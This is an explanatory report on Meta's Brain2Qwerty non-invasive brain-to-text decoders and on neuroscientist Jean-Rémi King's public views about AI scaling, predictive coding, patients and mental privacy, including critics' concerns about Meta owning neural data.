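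For every key press, Brain2Qwerty v1 analysed half a second of brain activity, starting 200 milliseconds before the press. One network detected patterns across the sensors, a second used the rest of the sentence as context, and a statistical model of Spanish corrected unlikely strings of letters. With MEG, the average character error rate was 32% in the preprint and 29% in the version published in *Nature Neuroscience*, with 18% for the best participant, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*.

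Version 1 had to know exactly when each key was pressed. Someone who is paralysed can't supply that information.

### How Brain2Qwerty v2 works

Version 2 does without the timings. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine healthy volunteers with MEG for ten hours each, ten times as much per person as before. The volunteers heard English sentences and typed them, about 22,000 in all. *Text Without Typing* describes three stages of decoding:

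1. **Characters.** A network called the encoder takes the continuous MEG signal and produces a string of letters and spaces. It has to work out for itself where one letter ends and the next begins.
2. **Words.** A second network, the aligner, uses the predicted spaces to group the encoder's activations into words. It averages each group and moves the result towards the representation of the correct word in Qwen3, an existing language model, and away from those of other words.
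3. **Sentences.** Qwen3 receives the string of letters and the word representations, and writes the most likely sentence. The team had fine-tuned it on brain data for this job.

Zhang and colleagues also had AI agents try to improve the system. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, three agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 found useful changes to the training when the task was narrow. When it was open-ended, they rewrote so much code that most of their experiments crashed. Engineers chose the final settings.

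### What a 39% word error rate means

The average word error rate was 39%. To calculate it, researchers line up the decoded sentence with the true one and count the wrong words ($S$), the missing words ($D$) and the added words ($I$). They divide the total by $N$, the number of words in the true sentence:

$$
\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}
$$

If someone types "the children walked to school in the rain" and the system produces "the child walked to the school in rain", the output has one wrong word ("child"), one added word ("the" before "school") and one missing word ("the" before "rain"). Three errors in eight words is an error rate of 37.5%, close to the average for v2, but the meaning is almost unchanged.

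The meaning of a sentence is sometimes lost. For the participant with the worst results, v2 decoded "cars are not allowed on this road" as "had she not fallen down the stairs". Only "not" is correct, so the word error rate is six out of seven, or 86%.

The language model is responsible for this kind of failure. The Decoder gives these average error rates for the encoder alone, for the encoder with v1's statistical correction, and for the full v2 system:

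| System | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with v1's correction | 43% | 26% |
| Full v2 system | 39% | 31% |

The full system gets the most words right but also the most characters wrong. When the brain signal is unclear, Qwen3 still writes a fluent sentence, which may be very different from the one the person typed. The team considers words and meaning more important than letters. But someone reading a patient's output can tell from garbled spelling that something has gone wrong, and has no such warning when the system produces a well-formed sentence the patient never intended.

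The table also suggests that the large language model contributed less than the attention it received implies. It cut the word error rate by four percentage points compared with the older correction. *Myovox* (2026), a study of decoding speech from face muscles, notes that Zhang and colleagues identify encoder quality as the main factor.

The encoder's character error rate fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to roughly 25% with all 90, and *Text Without Typing* reports no sign of a plateau. Zhang and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data lowers the error rate by roughly the same amount. These figures imply a drop of 11 or 12 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, little more than two further doublings would bring the error rate to zero, so the improvement must slow down at some point, though nobody yet knows how much data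 it will take to reach that point.

Meta AI compares v2's 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The 8% seems to come from an earlier fMRI study, which The Decoder says got 92 to 94% of words wrong. fMRI is too slow to separate individual words, so much of the gap comes from the choice of scanner and task. Surgical implants are a more demanding comparison, since they have achieved word error rates below 2% for typing.

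### Can it work in real time, and for patients?

Meta AI calls v2 "capable of real-time sentence decoding", which goes further than the research. The paper's abstract uses "real-time" to describe the MEG recordings and does not claim that text appears as someone types. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) correctly says that v2 cannot work in real time, but also says that it needs to know when each key is pressed, which was true only of v1. The Decoder, which summarises the paper in more detail, says that working without keystroke timings removes an important obstacle to real-time use, but that the system cannot yet decode in real time.

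Results vary widely from person to person. The best participant had a word error rate of 22%, and 28% of that person's sentences had no errors. Training on everyone's data together reduced the median participant's word error rate from 66.5% to 47.8%, according to *Text Without Typing*. That median is surprisingly high compared with the average of 39%, and the two figures may come from different versions of the system.

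Another obstacle is that the scanner fills a room and is designed for hospitals, so nobody could use it for everyday conversation. Newer MEG sensors work at room temperature and could be made portable. In the team's tests, v2 did almost as well with half the usual number of sensors.

The hardest problem, which a portable scanner would not solve, is making the method work for people who cannot type. Everyone in both studies could type, and the signal came mainly from the part of the brain that controls the fingers. The Next Web reports that completely paralysed people are unlikely to benefit unless the team rebuilds the task around imagined movement instead of real keystrokes. Paralysed people with implants have produced text by attempting to write or speak, so actual movement may not be essential. King's team would have to show that MEG can detect an attempted keystroke as well as a real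 one, in people whose brains may have changed since they last typed.

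## What has he said in public about AI and reading brain activity?

King has given most of his views in interviews. His longest discussion of AI was with The Decoder on 14 March 2025. He discussed mental privacy most fully in *Mindreading with Jean Rémi-King*, an episode of Neil deGrasse Tyson's science podcast StarTalk. The episode was recorded before his team published its 2025 study of children with implanted electrodes. He often tells the interviewer when he is giving an opinion rather than a result.

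### Reasoning and prediction

King told The Decoder that concepts such as reasoning and thinking may need re-evaluating given what deep learning can now do. He also said that AI had not changed his mind, because he had been drawn to neuroscience by the idea that thinking must come down to physics. He said he was no expert on reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, but he was interested in whether those steps should be words or abstract representations that the model never puts into language.

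King described a "love-hate relationship" with predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. The general ideas appeal to him, but he said researchers struggle to make them precise enough to test. He thinks minimizing prediction error increasingly looks sufficient for useful representations to emerge, though he added that it may not be necessary and that nobody fully understands why it is enough.

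The success of language models is good evidence that prediction can be enough for machines. King said only that something similar is "presumably" happening in the brain, and he was right to be cautious, given Antonello and Huth's objections.

Karl Friston, who did much to popularise predictive coding, is far more sceptical than King about what AI models can teach neuroscientists. He told IBM in 2026 that large generative models "cannot advance our understanding of the brain", because understanding means explaining. King called AI a "paradigm shift" for neuroscience in the same article. Friston's "cannot" seems too strong, since a model that explains nothing can still help researchers choose which experiments to run. But King himself admits that nobody knows why prediction works so well, which is the kind of missing explanation Friston is talking about.

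King also thinks an intelligent system has to anticipate what will happen much later, not just predict the next moment. He called it his "strong belief" that finding an architecture for this is a hard problem. Although he told StarTalk that his team wants to "make better AI algorithms", his group has left the search for this architecture to others because he thinks a neuroscience laboratory is unlikely to produce a breakthrough one.

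### Does language need the senses?

King said his answer to this question was personal opinion and that there was no scientific consensus. He contrasted Francisco Varela, who held that thinking is rooted in the senses and in movement, with Noam Chomsky, who has argued that the brain's language system is largely independent. King leans towards Chomsky's view. He said that people blind from birth reason perfectly well and do as well as sighted people on IQ tests. He said the same of deaf people, although deafness can sometimes affect language development.

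This is good evidence that language doesn't depend on any one sense, but weaker evidence that it can do without the senses altogether, because a blind child still hears speech and handles objects, and a deaf child can see signs and faces.

King saw promise in training AI on several kinds of input. He said developers were running short of new text, while the supply of video was almost limitless. But he thought it was still difficult to build a combined model that beat a specialised one at its own task.

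### Is scaling enough?

By March 2025, King considered it obvious that larger models and more data would not be enough to produce intelligence, though many people had believed they would be when ChatGPT appeared. He said performance improved with size, but not at a "reasonable or sustainable" pace.

AI then improved very quickly. ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning with visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. King had said he expected another leap, but anyone who took his remarks to mean that progress was about to stall would have been badly wrong.

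We can't tell from the two scores whether scale produced the improvement. Between one model and the next, a developer can add computing power, change the training data, reward the model for correct reasoning or give it more time on each puzzle, and the score reflects the combined effect. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, as Raugel and colleagues did with DINOv3. Even then, "scale" and "new methods" overlap, because a company may discover a new training method and then use far more computing power on it.

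People also disagree about which achievements matter. After a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a strange sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*).

King's comparison with children is a separate claim about how much experience a system needs to learn. A model could get full marks on every reasoning test and still need vastly more text than a child. He told The Decoder that children learn language from "just a few million words", and repeated the figure to IBM in 2026. But his own estimate that children are exposed to 13,000 to 20,000 words a day implies a higher total, about 5 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 37 million by the age of five. He told StarTalk that large language models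 need trillions of words. Even one trillion is about 27,000 times the higher figure for a five-year-old, so his argument still holds.

On StarTalk, he concluded that the architecture or training principles behind today's AI must be "really, really mediocre". That may be too harsh. In the same episode, he said that the human ability to learn language must be partly innate, whereas AI architectures start out "remarkably blank". So some of the text a model needs may make up for what a child inherits, and comparing only the number of words each needs exaggerates how badly the model learns.

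His comparison of energy use has a similar weakness. He told The Decoder that the brain runs on "just a few watts", and later told IBM that it uses 20. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. Training and running a large model takes far more, but the model may serve millions of people, so it would be fairer to compare the energy used per task. King thought much more efficient hardware was possible but probably not imminent.

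He also saw no conceptual advance since 2017 as large as the transformer. He considered newer attention mechanisms incremental, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. He expected a far more efficient architecture or training method to appear eventually, but said this was "just a belief" with no data behind it. His team still used transformers in 2026, for both TRIBE v2 and Brain2Qwerty v2, which fits his view that nothing had replaced them. One could reasonably argue that training reasoning models was itself a major conceptual advance, even if the underlying network stayed much the same.

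In June 2026, Meta AI suggested that more data alone could further narrow the gap between his own team's Brain2Qwerty and surgical implants. This is compatible with what King said about language models. Each gain requires doubling the data, which is the kind of data-intensive progress he had complained about.

### Products and patients

King has described helping patients as the long-term goal since at least 2022. That September, he told McCluskey (2022), in *Meta Is Building AI That Reads Brainwaves*, that he wanted to find a way to help people who cannot communicate after a brain injury or a lack of oxygen, without putting electrodes in their brains. He acknowledged that this was far off, since patients need a bedside device that decodes what they want to say, and his team had only decoded what healthy people were hearing. He said reviewers were asking what use that was when the researchers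 already knew what the people had heard. King saw it as a proof of principle that the recordings contained richer information than people had thought.

He also told her that the research was "not directed top-down by Meta" and "not designed for products". In February 2025 he told MIT Technology Review, "Our effort is not at all towards products," and said, "I don't think there is a path for products because it's too difficult." The first of these two remarks also appears in The Express Tribune's *Meta’s Brain Typing Breakthrough*.

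Meta was more hopeful when it announced Brain2Qwerty v2 in June 2026. Meta AI said the research could make "a real difference" for millions of people whose brain lesions prevent them from communicating, and argued that surgical implants are hard to provide on a large scale. Lévy and colleagues had already named people who have lost the ability to communicate as the eventual beneficiaries in February 2025, so the purpose had not changed. Meta released the training code but did not announce a device.

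Even so, the two statements are hard to reconcile, because a communication aid for patients is a product that somebody would have to make, test and sell. King's remark fits Meta's case for patients if he meant only consumer gadgets. But if he meant any product, patients would have to wait for a very different technology, since Brain2Qwerty still needs a room-sized scanner and people who can type.

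His medical hopes go beyond communication. On StarTalk he said that non-invasive decoding might help doctors tell whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, the problem he worked on for his doctorate. He told IBM that doctors could soon detect neurological disorders earlier, match treatments better to each patient and depend less on expensive scanners. These predictions concern TRIBE v2 and similar models, and the article gives no patient results to support them.

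### Could anyone read your mind?

McCluskey writes in her introduction that she and King discussed ethical implications, but the condensed interview in Time contains nothing about privacy or consent. King said much more on StarTalk. He said scientists can decode what someone is seeing or hearing, and some of the brain's control of movement, because they know what to match with each recording. They can do better than chance with imagined pictures, but he said the reconstructions wouldn't convince anyone who looked at them. He also said nobody can extract a person's train of thought or password.

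King thinks the main obstacle to reading thoughts from brain activity is physics, and that better algorithms won't remove it. Brain signals are so noisy that researchers often have to average many repetitions, and people can't repeat a passing thought on request. The best reconstructions of pictures needed 20 to 40 hours of recordings from each person. An MRI scanner also needs a very strong magnetic field around the person, which rules out a consumer version. King therefore considered the present risk limited, but said scientists should work out how a greater risk might arise.

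One of the hosts imagined a government using a scanner during an interrogation. King answered that a state willing to do this wouldn't need an MRI to force information out of someone. He is probably right, but his answer doesn't cover people who volunteer their data without knowing what a company might learn from it.

His argument from physics is also weaker for EEG, because anyone can buy an EEG headset. Columbia University's *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* counts a Meta study among several that have shown "effective language decoding" with EEG caps. "Effective" is generous, because King's team could rarely identify the right speech clip with EEG. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste claim more broadly in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices can already infer inner language, attention, emotion and sexual orientation from signals at the scalp. A company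 could learn something private about a customer this way without reconstructing a sentence. King's reassurance applies much better to reading thoughts than to guesses of this kind.

Consent offers some protection for now. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) points out that decoding depends heavily on the individual, and that participants can disrupt it by thinking about something else. On StarTalk, King described asking epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes if they wanted to take part in an experiment.

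Consent is harder to manage when researchers pool recordings from many studies, as they did for TRIBE v2. Someone who agreed to listen to stories for one experiment may not have expected to help train a general model of the brain. TRIBE v2 can also predict the responses of people it was never trained on. It is an encoding model, and other researchers have used such models to decode language from fMRI. Models like it might eventually reduce the hours of recording needed to decode each person's brain activity, though that person would still have to lie in a scanner.

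King pointed out that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already limits how researchers can use brain-imaging data, and that France forbids using brain data for marketing. He said that decisions about such rules must keep up with the science and that the public should take part in the discussion. He has no clear public position on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI regulation in general. The chapter list of *JR King* (2022), a 55-minute Towards Data Science podcast interview, includes neither subject.

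### Why critics worry about Meta

Some critics worry more about who will own brain data later than about what a scanner can do today. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, argues that big technology companies already have enormous power through the data they collect, and that society must not let them own data from our brains as well. It cites a 2024 survey of 30 neurotechnology companies in the United States, 29 of which set no limits on the type or amount of neural data they could collect from users. The editorial doesn't mention King's team. Its example from Meta is a wristband, launched in 2025, that lets people control smart glasses with slight wrist movements.

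New privacy laws in Chile and four US states protect direct recordings of nerve activity, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*. The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany fear that these laws are insufficient, because companies could combine neural recordings with other digital data and sell what they infer about someone's mental health or politics. In a passage from Nature reprinted by Law in Action, Ienca compares adding neural data to "giving steroids to the existing data economy". This worry applies especially to Meta, which already holds a great deal of information about its users.

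Meta has wanted a consumer product of this kind before. In QOSHE's repost of *Meta’s brain-to-text tech is here. We are not remotely ready* (2025), the Vox journalist Celia Ford recalls that the company announced plans for technology to let people type with their brains. According to Postreads' *Penny for your thoughts?*, Meta later abandoned a headband that grew out of this work but kept supporting academic research. In *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, Naveen complains that with TRIBE v2, the technology has arrived before people have the vocabulary to govern it.

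When StarTalk asked King about Meta's "end game", he said he could only explain what his own team was trying to do. He regards open publication as part of the safeguard, because it lets everyone see what is possible. Publishing makes secret progress less likely, but it also gives other companies the code, and it depends on Meta continuing to let its researchers publish.
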